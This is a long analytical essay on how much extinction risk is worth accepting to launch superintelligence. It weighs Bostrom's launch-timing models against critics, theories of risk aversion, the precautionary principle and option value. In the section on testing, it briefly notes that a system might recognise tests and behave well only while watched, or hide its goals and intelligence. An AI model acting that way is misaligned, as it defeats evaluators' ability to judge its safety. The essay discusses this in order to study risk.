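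That function has no upper limit. For comparison, suppose the utility of L further years is 1 − exp(−L/40), which can never exceed 1 and already reaches 0.63 at 40 years. The table shows the cut-offs under each assumption, as if people were certain to live exactly their life expectancy.

| Life expectancy after success | Every year counts equally | γ = 0.26 | Utility with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
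| 60 years | 33% | 26% | 19% |
| 80 years | 50% | 40% | 27% |
| 200 years | 80% | 70% | 36% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 93% | 37% |

With a ceiling, the cut-off for 1,400 years falls from 97% to 37%, and even an endless life would not raise it. The scale of 40 years is only an illustration, and nobody knows how much people would value their thousandth year. But γ = 0.26 looks too low for gambles like this. It implies that people should accept a 40% chance of dying today to double their remaining years, which is little better than the coin toss that Bostrom expects them to refuse.

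Even 37% is well above the median researcher's estimate of 10% in an AI Impacts survey. So if the only choice were between launching now and never launching, and if only people now alive counted, launching would be the better choice under most published estimates of the risk. The case for caution is much stronger if people can also delay the launch.

### What a delay costs

Delaying the launch gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people die in the meantime. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% and safety research lowers it by a tenth each year. A year's delay then adds two percentage points to the chance of success. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people die during that year, and each of them would have had an 80% chance of a very long life if the launch had gone ahead. Averaged over everyone, that loss is also two percentage points, so the gain and the loss cancel out. At these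 rates, waiting is better until the risk falls below 20%, after which launching is better.

More exactly, the planner should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r),

where r is the rate at which the risk falls, about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year. The table gives the result for different rates of progress. It follows Bostrom's formula throughout, because his own table has 14.3 years in one place where the formula gives 31.

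| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 10 months | 1 year | 1.1 years |

An early launch makes more sense if safety research lowers the risk very slowly, because people would die during the wait for little gain in safety, or very quickly, because the work would soon be done. Long waits make sense when the starting risk is high and research lowers it at a moderate rate.

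The option of waiting also lowers the risk that enormous benefits can justify. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk approaches 100% as the benefits grow without limit. But if the risk is falling by 10% a year, even an infinitely good future would not justify launching at a risk above about 19%, because the better the future would be, the more it matters to reach it at all, and a short wait improves the odds. This counts against the argument that the benefits are too large to allow any delay.

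Bostrom cites a forerunner, Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), which weighs background risk against transition risk, the one-off danger of launching a superintelligence. Binder's planner wants humanity to survive. If the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year and the transition risk falls by 10% a year, the planner should wait until the transition risk is about 1%. Bostrom's formula is almost the same, but it replaces the 0.1% annual risk of extinction with an individual's 2.5% annual risk of death. That change alone raises the acceptable risk from about 1% to 19%.

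The 2.5% is too high for short delays. Bostrom gets it by dividing one by the 40 years people have left on average, as though a child were as likely to die this year as a pensioner. With 8.2 billion people, that rate would mean about 560,000 deaths a day, more than three times the 170,000 he reports. Most of the deaths behind the 40-year average are still decades away. At the real death rate of about 0.76% a year, and with the risk of extinction falling by 10% a year, the planner should wait until the risk is about 6%, not 19%. The death rate would rise somewhat as the present population aged. If it had reached 1.1% by the time of the launch, the wait from a starting risk of 50% would be about 16 years, instead of the nine implied by the 2.5% rate.

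People's interests also differ. In Bostrom's model with 10% progress and a starting risk of 50%, someone with ten years left should want to wait about four months, and someone with 60 years left nearly 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He rejects the objection that the young should come first because a person who has had 70 good years has already had a full life. He thinks it mistakes the miseries of old age for a limit on the value of life, and cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest in excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, though we can infer little from it about how much risk they would impose on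 their grandchildren.

### Discounting and better lives

Bostrom then changes the model by discounting later years at 3% a year, supposing that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and finally adding diminishing marginal utility, with γ at 0.26. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Wait at 20% risk, falling 10% a year | Wait at 50% risk, falling 10% a year | Wait at 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
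|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life twice as good | None | 6.7 years | None |
| γ = 0.26 | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting makes the planner more willing to delay the launch here, because it shrinks the value of the centuries that people would enjoy only after a successful launch. It can instead make the planner want to launch earlier if life afterwards would be many times better, since an impatient person wants the better life to begin soon.

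Bostrom accepts the complaint that his figure of 1,400 years is arbitrary, and says he chose it to illustrate the point. But the figure hardly matters once future years are discounted. At a 3% discount rate, the cut-off for launching now rather than never is 44% if people would live for 1,400 years and 45% if they would live for a billion. The discount rate matters far more than the lifespan, because the cut-off was 97% without discounting.

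In the last column, the best wait goes from nothing to 29 years, back to nothing and then to more than four years, although the danger stays the same. This variation supports Bostrom's advice not to focus too much on the exact numbers. He finds more reliably that the best delay is usually under ten years unless the starting risk is very high or progress is slow, though even this depends on counting only people now alive.

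### A pause at the last moment

Bostrom expects safety research to progress rapidly once a system capable of becoming a superintelligence exists, because researchers can then examine that system directly and use its help. Until then, they can study only weaker systems. He expects progress to slow after researchers have solved the easier problems.

In one of his scenarios, the system already exists and the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. The first two columns below show his results, and the third follows from the assumed rates.

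| Risk when the system is ready | Best pause | Risk left at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 1% |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.5% |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 26% |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 32% |

The same lengths recur because each pause ends when Bostrom assumes progress slows down. If the 25% rate lasted for three years instead of one, the best pause starting from a 50% risk would last more than three years. So the advice to pause for about a year is only as reliable as his guess about how long the rapid progress will last. A planner who starts from a 50% risk and follows this advice still launches with a one-in-four chance of killing everyone.

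If rapid progress on safety begins only when the system exists, it can make sense to build it quickly and then pause before launching it, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system is five years away and the risk would be 20% if someone could launch it today. If the planner can speed up development, the best plan in Bostrom's model is to build the system at once, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

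The plan works only if people who have raced to build the system can then stop. Bostrom notes that it is unclear which company is ahead and that any lead is a matter of months. A company that is three months ahead can't pause for 1.3 years without losing its lead, unless its competitors pause too. Someone who doubts that competitors would pause has good reason to slow down earlier, even if a month of delay adds less safety at that stage.

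Bostrom also considers tests of how dangerous the system is. He imagines that its risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and that it fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. The average risk is then 50% before any test and about 20% after a single pass. Launching soon after several passes and working longer after several failures is better than fixing a date in advance. But a system that recognised a test might behave well until it was over. Häggström similarly argues that a superintelligence with bad goals might hide both its goals and its intelligence. He was responding to Amodei, who said that everyone in Washington would know if such powerful AI existed. If a system could hide its goals during tests, even many passes would be weak evidence of safety.

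The effects of a pause also depend on who imposes it. A company with a lead can pause on its own, and its pause ends naturally when a competitor catches up. A government ban can last longer, but if it exempts national security, it may move the work into secret military projects. An international ban could prevent that, but it would need strict enforcement and might become permanent. Bostrom lists other ways a pause could do harm. If it came too early and nothing happened, people might refuse to pause later. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance dangerously fast afterwards. These worries are reasonable, but he gives no probabilities for them and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

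OpenAI's pauses in 2026 came closest to a company stopping on its own. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and in September it paused work on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Even if the risk fell by 70% a year, the rate Bostrom assumes for the first months after a capable system exists, two weeks would lower a 20% risk only to about 19%. Amodei's proposal of September 2026, which aimed to gain an extra year or two, is much closer to the length Bostrom recommends. How much that time would reduce the risk depends on when it came. If present systems are similar enough to a superintelligence for researchers to learn from them quickly, 1.3 years could halve the risk. If the risk is still falling by 5% a year, two years would lower it only from 20% to 18%.

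### Future generations and what people want

Bostrom's earlier work made future generations the main reason to prevent extinction, so it is surprising that this paper leaves them out. Häggström accuses him of making the case for speed while leaving himself free to say, if anyone objects, that he was only exploring what one view implies. Bostrom has told critics that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is correct all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and that it is worth working out what each part implies. He adds that governments behave more as if they served their present citizens than as if they served everyone who might ever live.

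That is a fair defence of the method. But Bostrom also states, without that condition, that surgery is the appropriate comparison, and a reader could easily take this for his overall judgement.

The model can show how much its result depends on leaving out future generations. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, and that every year of life counts equally.

| Launch | Risk of extinction at launch | People now alive who die before it | Average years left for people now alive |
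|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | None | 700 |
| In 8.8 years | 32% | 20% | 774 |
| In 21 years | 17% | 41% | 703 |
| In 60 years | 2% | 78% | 336 |

People now alive do best if the launch comes in 8.8 years. Launching today and launching in 21 years are about equally good for them, but waiting cuts the risk of extinction from 50% to 17%. So anyone who gives future generations even a little weight should prefer waiting 21 years to launching today. Compared with launching in 8.8 years, waiting 21 years reduces the life expectancy of people now alive by 9% and nearly halves the risk of extinction. Many people might accept that for the sake of their descendants, though another fifth of the present population would die before the launch.

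A related objection is that the model counts only the length and quality of people's lives, while people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Häggström expects that an average person, if asked, wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in order to live to 1,000, though he has no survey to support this. He thinks it would be a kind of paternalism to risk everyone's life on the grounds that people are confused about what they really want. Separately, he objects that Bostrom never mentions consent.

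Grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while young people may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents, so Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. This is plausible for concern about particular people alive now, but not for the wish that humanity should continue, because hardly anyone has the opposite wish. Bostrom accepts that people have such preferences and says that they belong in a different analysis. But they are preferences of people now alive, so even a person-affecting view has some reason to count them.

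### Longer lives without superintelligence

The case for haste depends on people now alive otherwise dying at about the usual age. But ordinary medical research or weaker AI systems might find a way to slow ageing. If people now alive had a one-in-ten chance of reaching the same 1,400 years without superintelligence, their life expectancy without it would be 176 years instead of 40, and the cut-off for launching now rather than never would fall from 97% to 87%. With an even chance, the cut-off would be 49%.

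Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough would justify a much longer wait. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would lead to about as many deaths as a delay of less than ten years does now. He also models a world in which the death rate drops to its lowest level as soon as a capable system exists. The best pauses get longer, but not dramatically, partly because safety research makes most of its progress early and partly because his 3% discount rate still gives less weight to later benefits. At a rate of 1.5%, some pauses become much longer.

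Critics complain that Bostrom never estimates how likely a breakthrough against ageing is, although he models safety research in great detail. They also ask why he ignores the option of preserving people's brains after death so that a later superintelligence could revive them. Bostrom has replied that progress against ageing has been slow. He thinks there is some chance that present preservation methods work, but hardly anyone uses them. He agrees that progress in either field would be a good way to reduce the harm of waiting.

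The critics are right that this gap matters. Someone who wants to save people who are dying now could fund medicine as well as superintelligence, and medical research does not carry the same risk of killing everyone. But a small chance of a breakthrough changes the calculation only a little, as the 87% figure shows, and nobody has good evidence that the chance is large.

### Killing 97 per cent of people

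Suppose a machine would kill 97% of humanity and let the rest live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. By Bostrom's first calculation, using the machine is slightly better than doing nothing, and as good as a gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. He accepts the arithmetic, since he says in a footnote that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Nearly everyone would find the machine monstrous. Critics conclude that people who reject the machine should also reject the gamble, which is worse in one way because extinction would leave no survivors to rebuild.

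Bostrom has replied that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. His calculation shows only that life expectancy would rise, and his later models include considerations it omits. This is a good answer for a 97% risk, but the same comparison applies to smaller risks. At a 19% risk, the equivalent would be killing more than 1.5 billion people so that the others could live for 1,400 years.

He also suggests that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress. The distinction has some merit, since most people think it worse to kill someone than to expose them to a risk. But a company that launched a superintelligence knowing it had a 19% chance of killing everyone would be doing more than allowing technology to progress.

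His other reply is that the machine leaves people with very unequal lives, while in the gamble they all live or all die, which someone who cares about equality may count in the gamble's favour. But if the gamble fails, people are equal only in that they are all dead, and it is hard to see how that is better than an unequal world in which 246 million people survive.

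## What aversion to risk and precaution recommend

Bostrom and Jones weigh every outcome by its probability, so in their models a 10% chance of extinction counts a tenth as much as certain extinction. Many people think bad outcomes deserve more weight than this. Others think probabilities as unreliable as those for AI shouldn't decide the matter. Whether these views favour caution, as they seem to, depends heavily on what happens if nobody builds AI.

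### Two kinds of aversion to risk

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes two people who would each rather have one cup of coffee than toss a coin for two cups or none. One can't tolerate more than one cup, so a second would be worth nothing to them. The other enjoys each cup as much as the one before, but won't readily give up a guaranteed cup for a chance of more. Expected-utility theory attributes all aversion to risk to diminishing marginal utility, so it can account only for the first person. The aversion to risk in Jones's and Bostrom's models comes from diminishing marginal utility.

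The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that this account must be incomplete. Suppose someone maximises expected utility and, however rich they were, would refuse a coin toss that could win them $110 or lose them $100. They must then also refuse any coin toss that could lose them $1,000, whatever the prize. Many people would refuse the first bet, but hardly anyone would refuse the second if the prize were a billion dollars.

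The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a rule in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that suits the second coffee drinker. The value of a gamble with two outcomes is

worst + w(p) × (best − worst),

where p is now the chance of the better outcome, not of extinction, and w(p) is the weight that this chance receives. If w(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If w(p) = p², an even chance of the better outcome gets a weight of only a quarter. Someone who used p² and valued every dollar equally would refuse the $110 bet, but would risk $1,000 for any prize above $3,000.

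In the simple superintelligence gamble, where the status quo is safe and success is worth B, the rule with p² lowers the risk cut-off from 1 − 1/B to 1 − 1/√B. The table also shows the cut-offs with a 20% background risk.

| Utility of success (B) | Expected utility, safe status quo | Buchak's rule, safe status quo | Expected utility, 20% background risk | Buchak's rule, 20% background risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
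| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 18% | 47% | 35% |
| 10 | 90% | 68% | 92% | 75% |
| 35 | 97% | 83% | 98% | 86% |

The rule makes a large difference when success would be only moderately good, but it doesn't fix a model in which the benefits are enormous. It lowers a 97% cut-off to 83%, and anyone who finds 97% absurd will hardly be satisfied with 83%. The two kinds of aversion can also be combined. In Jones's instant singularity with γ = 2, diminishing marginal utility alone gives a cut-off of 14.3%, and using p² as well lowers it to 7.4%.

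The first row shows that aversion to risk is not the same as a preference for the status quo. If AI's only benefit would be to remove the background risk, both options have the same best and worst outcomes. The better option is then the one less likely to end in extinction, however averse to risk someone is.

In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew discusses a case that seems to count against the rule. A birdwatcher must choose on Monday between a reserve where she will certainly see 49 new species and one where she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has. The two possibilities are equally likely. On Tuesday she faces a similar choice, except that the risky reserve has 100 species only if the migration has started. If she is slightly averse to risk, she chooses the safe reserve both times and sees 98 species, although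 taking both risks would have guaranteed her 100. Pettigrew answers that if she knows about both choices in advance, she should treat them as one decision and take both risks. This is a good answer, but it makes the rule's advice depend on which risks people consider together. A government that considers AI alone may reach a different conclusion from one that also considers whether AI would reduce the danger from pandemics or war.

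### A risk-averse argument for extinction

Pettigrew (2022) argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that, under Buchak's rule, someone who wants as much happiness as possible but is averse to risk may have reason to hasten human extinction rather than prevent it. He imagines a donor who can do nothing, give to a charity that works to prevent extinction, or give to one that works towards a painless end for humanity. Either gift changes the probability of extinction by one in 100,000.

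Pettigrew considers four possible futures and measures their value in years of extraordinarily happy life. In the worst, ten billion people at a time suffer for a billion years. When there are more than two outcomes, Buchak's rule starts with the value of the worst and adds each successive improvement multiplied by w(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. Pettigrew uses w(p) = p^1.5, which is less cautious than p². The last two columns follow from his figures.

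| Future | Value | Probability | Share of expected value | Share under Buchak's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 100 trillion | 0.3 trillion |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | About 99% | 0.1 trillion | 0.1 trillion |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | −1 trillion | −1.5 trillion |

Preventing extinction makes both the happy and the miserable future slightly more likely. By expected value, this is an excellent bet, because the happy future counts for a hundred times as much as the miserable one. Under Buchak's rule, the miserable future counts for nearly five times as much as the happy one, so the donor should prefer extinction.

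This result arises mainly because the weight on the happy future falls by a factor of 316, while the weight on misery rises by only half. The fall is so large because Pettigrew gives the happy future a probability of only one in 100,000, and raising a very small number to the power of 1.5 makes it much smaller. If the happy future were more likely than about one in 10,000, and the miserable one were still a hundred times less likely than the happy one, the same donor should pay to prevent extinction. If the probability were squared instead, the threshold would be 1%. Many people who work to prevent extinction would put the chance of a long and happy future well above both thresholds.

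Pettigrew's worry remains even with more hopeful numbers. With a 10% chance of the happy future, a donor who uses p^1.5 should still prefer extinction if the miserable future's chance is above about 3%, while for a donor who maximises expected value it would have to be above 10%. Aversion to risk therefore gives more weight to fates worse than extinction, which is a reason to care about them but doesn't yet justify wanting humanity to end.

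Pettigrew's result holds when he changes the probability of extinction and the size of the donation's effect, but it is less robust to other changes. With p^1.5, it reverses if art, knowledge and other achievements make the best future more than about 2.5 times as good. If the donations also improve the odds that a surviving humanity is happy, the answer depends heavily on the donor's aversion to risk. Pettigrew doesn't ask readers to act on the argument, and he leaves open whether they should reject the values it starts from.

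Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) give a good practical reply in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*. Someone who fears a long miserable future can work against what would make it miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism. Turning a given chance of misery into a chance of happiness is better than turning it into a chance of extinction, however averse to risk one is. The realistic ways of hastening extinction would also be painful, and could make lasting misery more likely. Rushing towards dangerous AI, for example, might leave people alive but powerless. This defeats the practical case for hastening extinction, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh admit that it doesn't show that survival is the better gamble.

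Pettigrew also extends the argument to people who aren't averse to risk. In his example, eight hikers are roped together on a mountain, and if the leader falls, all of them will be badly hurt. She can't consult the others, but she knows that three of the eight would rather turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, and infers that when a choice might harm other people, the preferences of the more cautious among them should count for more. Most people are averse to risk, and future people probably will be too, so everyone might have to choose as if they were.

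Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest a simpler explanation, that the leader shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent. They also show that it is hard to base choices on future people's attitudes to risk. Suppose a couple could have a child in their turbulent twenties or a different child in their stable thirties. The first child would be cautious and have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life. The second would be bold and certain of a satisfactory life. The couple should wait by the cautious child's standards but not by the bold child's. In *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long run future*, Andreas Mogensen objects more generally that no known way of combining people's attitudes gives acceptable results when a choice affects who will exist. Together these are strong reasons not to require everyone to adopt Pettigrew's cautious rule.

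### Choosing without reliable probabilities

Buchak's rule still requires probabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor, among others, deny that anyone has good ones for extinction from AI. Maximin, the oldest rule that doesn't use probabilities, tells us to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the status quo is completely safe, maximin forbids building superintelligence even if the risk of extinction is one in a trillion. But if humanity might die out either way, the worst outcomes are equally bad, so maximin ranks a 1% risk the same as a 99% risk.

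Maximin can be seen as an extreme version of Buchak's approach. If w(p) = pᵏ, the cut-off falls towards zero as k grows. In *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, Easwaran (2026) constructs a rule that gives the worst outcome infinite weight but still prefers a smaller chance of it, other things being equal. This avoids maximin's silliest result, which is indifference to how likely the worst outcome is, but a tiny difference in the worst case can still outweigh any benefit.

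A less drastic approach uses a range of probabilities. In an example from Daniel Ellsberg, a third of the balls in an urn are red, and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think fewer than a third are black. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think more than a third are black. No single set of probabilities explains both choices, and people seem to prefer bets whose odds they know.

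According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one rule for such cases is to work out each option's expected utility under every credible set of probabilities and choose the option whose lowest figure is highest. Suppose success is worth 10, failure is worth 0, and credible estimates of the risk run from 1% to 95%. The expected utility of building then lies between 0.5 and 9.9. Since 0.5 is less than the 1 guaranteed by a safe status quo, the rule favours not building. If the highest credible estimate were 89%, the lowest figure for building would be 1.1 and the rule would favour building, so the recommendation depends on which high estimates count as credible.

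The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a weighted average of the best and worst figures. In this example, giving the best figure a weight of just 6% is enough to favour building. The evidence doesn't establish whether the right weight is 2% or 20%. These rules are useful for showing how much the choice depends on a person's pessimism, but they don't determine how pessimistic to be.

### Precaution and its limits

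Governments more often appeal to the precautionary principle, which began in environmental policy. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, define it roughly as the principle that where an activity could do serious harm, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying preventive measures if the consequences of delay may be irreversible. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact content, but argue that it is a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI. In this form, the principle doesn't settle whether governments should require safety tests or ban superintelligence.

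Stronger versions of the precautionary principle forbid an activity until someone proves it safe. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein objected that these versions forbid everything, even bans, because banning a technology can also lead to deaths and nobody can prove that a ban is safe. He later defended a narrower principle that supports special measures against catastrophic risks, even when regulators can't reliably estimate how likely they are. It still requires regulators to consider the costs of those measures and any new dangers they create.

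In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner described three conditions under which a rule as strict as maximin would make sense. People have to lack reliable probabilities, some options have to risk an unacceptable outcome, and people have to care little about what they could gain beyond what the safest option guarantees. Extinction from AI arguably meets the first two conditions, and the dispute between caution and acceleration is largely about the third. A healthy person in a rich country may feel that the gains from AI are a luxury, while someone dying of cancer probably won't. The safest option also has to guarantee something tolerable, which it doesn't if humanity faces a serious threat without AI.

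### Ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four colleagues also restrict the principle to a few cases, those where harm could spread to everyone and can never be undone. They reject ordinary cost-benefit analysis in such cases because no later gains can make up for ruin.

Taleb's later book *Skin in the Game* (2018) compares a hundred people who each gamble at a casino for a day with one person who gambles there for a hundred days. If the twenty-eighth person goes bankrupt, the twenty-ninth is unaffected, but a lone gambler who goes bankrupt on day 28 cannot continue. Averages across many gamblers are therefore a poor guide for someone who keeps gambling alone, and humanity is in that person's position. As the example of repeated AI releases showed, small risks taken often enough make extinction almost certain.

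This is a good reason to take other technologies into account when deciding whether to approve one. It is a weaker reason to abandon expected value, because a planner can count the loss of every later bet as part of the harm of extinction, as calculations that include humanity's whole future already do.

The argument also doesn't always favour caution. A small risk that never ends makes ruin as certain as a series of reckless bets does. Suppose that the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, the figure in Binder's model, and that launching superintelligence carries a one-time risk of 10% but would end all other danger. Humanity then has a 37% chance of surviving the next thousand years without a launch and a 90% chance with one. Someone whose only aim is to avoid ruin should launch, unless there is a safer path than either. If AI instead adds a new danger every year, that aim is a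 strong reason not to launch.

### Fat tails

People may be unsure how bad a catastrophe could get, a problem the economist Martin Weitzman studied for climate change in a 2009 article. His dismal theorem shows that the expected loss can be infinite even though no possible outcome is infinitely bad. This happens if the probability of worse outcomes falls more slowly than their badness grows. Such a distribution has a fat tail, and Weitzman argued that people should expect one whenever they have too little data to know how extreme outcomes can be.

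For a simplified version, suppose a catastrophe halves everyone's consumption some number of times. With Jones's utility function for γ = 2, which is 7 − 1/c, each further halving roughly doubles the loss. Consumption never reaches zero, so every loss is finite. The probability of n halvings is 3/4ⁿ in the thin-tailed case and 1/(n(n + 1)) in the fat-tailed case.

| Halvings | Loss of utility | Probability, thin tail | Adds to expected loss | Probability, fat tail | Adds to expected loss |
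|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 75% | 0.75 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1 in 350,000 | 0.003 | 1 in 110 | 9.3 |
| 20 | About 1 million | 1 in 370 billion | 0.000003 | 1 in 420 | 2,500 |
| Total for all n | | | 2 | | No limit |

With the fat tail, the outcomes that add most to the total are always more extreme than any that anyone has considered. A government that took the total literally would give up almost everything today to make the future slightly safer.

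The economist William Nordhaus objected that the theorem holds only if the loss grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. But people accept small risks of death every day for modest rewards, so they don't treat death as infinitely bad. In Jones's model, death is a loss of 6 units. If no loss can be larger than that, the expected loss with the fat tail is only 3.

Weitzman knew that a limit of this kind removes the infinity, but he answered that the result then depends on where the limit is, and that nobody knows how to value the end of civilisation. The example supports him, since raising the limit from 6 to 1,000 increases the expected loss from 3 to about 116 with the fat tail, while with the thin tail it stays at or below 2. The theorem therefore shows that cost-benefit analysis can depend almost entirely on an assumption about the very worst outcomes, but not that people should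 pay any price for safety.

Weitzman's theorem matters less for extinction from AI than it may seem, because extinction is a definite outcome and many researchers give it a probability of several per cent, which is too high to count as a remote tail. The problem the theorem raises is more serious for futures of lasting suffering, because nobody knows how fast their probability falls as they get worse.

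### The risk of refusing and the value of waiting

The main difficulty for every form of precaution is that forgoing AI may also be catastrophic, as Leben pointed out. If nobody can estimate that risk reliably either, a principle that ignores probabilities applies equally to developing AI and forgoing it, so precaution favours neither unless one leaves more room to correct a mistake.

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed choices such as whether to develop a wilderness. People who preserve it this year can still develop it next year, but they can't restore it once they have developed it. If they expect to learn more in the meantime, being able to decide later has a value of its own, which economists call option value. Waiting to build superintelligence similarly keeps the choice open, whereas building one that kills everyone can't be undone.

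Suppose that success is worth 1.5 and a safe status quo is worth 1. Present methods of building superintelligence are equally likely to be completely safe or to carry a 60% risk of extinction. The average risk is 30%, just below the 33% cut-off, so building now is worth 1.05 and is slightly better than never building. But if people could first find out which case they are in, they would build only if it was safe. That plan is worth

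0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.25,

so waiting is better as long as it costs less than 0.2, a fifth of the value of the present world. If the research gives the right answer only three-quarters of the time, the plan is worth about 1.14, and waiting is worth less than half as much. If it teaches people nothing, waiting has no option value at all.

This result requires no extra aversion to risk, and it can hold even when refusing AI is dangerous. In the earlier example, an immediate launch gives humanity a 90% chance of lasting safety. If fifty years of research would lower the risk of the launch from 10% to 2%, waiting gives a 93% chance, after allowing for the background risk in those years.

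The argument supports delaying to learn something, but not refusing permanently, which would give up the option. Waiting also causes irreversible losses, including the deaths that Bostrom counts, and the option might disappear if competitors refuse to wait or a temporary ban becomes permanent.

People who follow Buchak's rule can have trouble valuing options. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine two planets whose civilisations have a 70% chance of both becoming utopias and a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0. With w(p) = p², the gamble on one planet is worth −2, so someone who follows the rule would prefer that planet to be empty. Suppose humanity has decided to die out for this reason, and can either do so now or wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of letting it prevent the other civilisation too.

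The rule values waiting at −15.5, far below the −2 for dying out at once, even though waiting might allow humanity to prevent a gamble that the rule rejects. Waiting halves the chances of both utopia and dystopia on the other planet, but the rule's weight on utopia falls from 49% to 12%, and its weight on dystopia only from 51% to 28%. The story is far-fetched, but it shows that aversion to risk and the wish to keep options open are separate reasons for caution and can conflict.

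### Whether safety work can backfire

Most of these arguments assume that safety work helps, or at worst wastes money. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present an argument that it could make things worse. In their example, a climber who is certain to fall is four feet above the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so a kind onlooker should refuse.

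The argument about AI has four premises. First, a serious failure, meaning an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, will happen at some point. Second, the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome. Third, safety work delays the first failure until AI is more powerful. Fourth, people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse. It follows that they shouldn't do safety work.

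The most obvious objection is to the first premise, since safety work might prevent failure for good, but it would have to be extremely reliable. If the early failure would kill 10,000 people and the later one would kill everyone, safety work raises the expected number of deaths at the first failure unless the chance of the later failure is below about one in 820,000. The three philosophers doubt that safety can become so good, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and machines, and near-perfect control requires a precision that destruction does not. Even if safety kept pace with danger on average, it would sometimes fall behind.

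The weaker part of the argument is its focus on the first failure. The philosophers consider a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. If only the village can be saved, saving it is plainly right, even though the first successful attack is then much worse. They reply that later AI disasters aren't certain in the same way, and that an early disaster might make people protect themselves better.

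If so, the case against safety work depends on the lessons of early disasters lowering the risk more than safety work would. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20%. A disaster that killed 10,000 people but frightened governments into lowering the risk to 19% would save 82 million lives on average. But if safety work would have lowered the risk to 18%, abandoning it would still be a terrible mistake. The argument gives no reason to expect the first result rather than the second. People may also learn from smaller incidents, since OpenAI paused part of its training after the Hugging Face break-in, in which nobody died.

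The argument is more convincing against particular kinds of safety work. If a measure makes AI look safe, it can attract investment and speed up the development of more dangerous systems. A measure that prevents small, visible failures but not the largest ones is much like the chalk. The philosophers allow that handles fixed to the rock would be different, because the climber could also grab them on the way down. Methods that limit the damage after a failure, or reveal dangerous goals before anyone launches a more powerful system, can make the worst outcome less likely even if they also help developers build more capable AI.

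## How much risk some people may impose on everyone

Jones's and Bostrom's models each have a planner who chooses for everyone, but they don't cover what gives the planner the right to do so. In practice, a few companies and governments make the choice. A person may reasonably take a risk that they have no right to impose on others. For example, someone may race along a cliff road alone, but not while driving a bus full of passengers.

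Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a passenger in a taxi with two close relatives. A bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Almost anybody would refuse. For someone with 40 years left, a 1% chance of death means losing nearly five months of life on average, about 42,000 times the time the jump would save.

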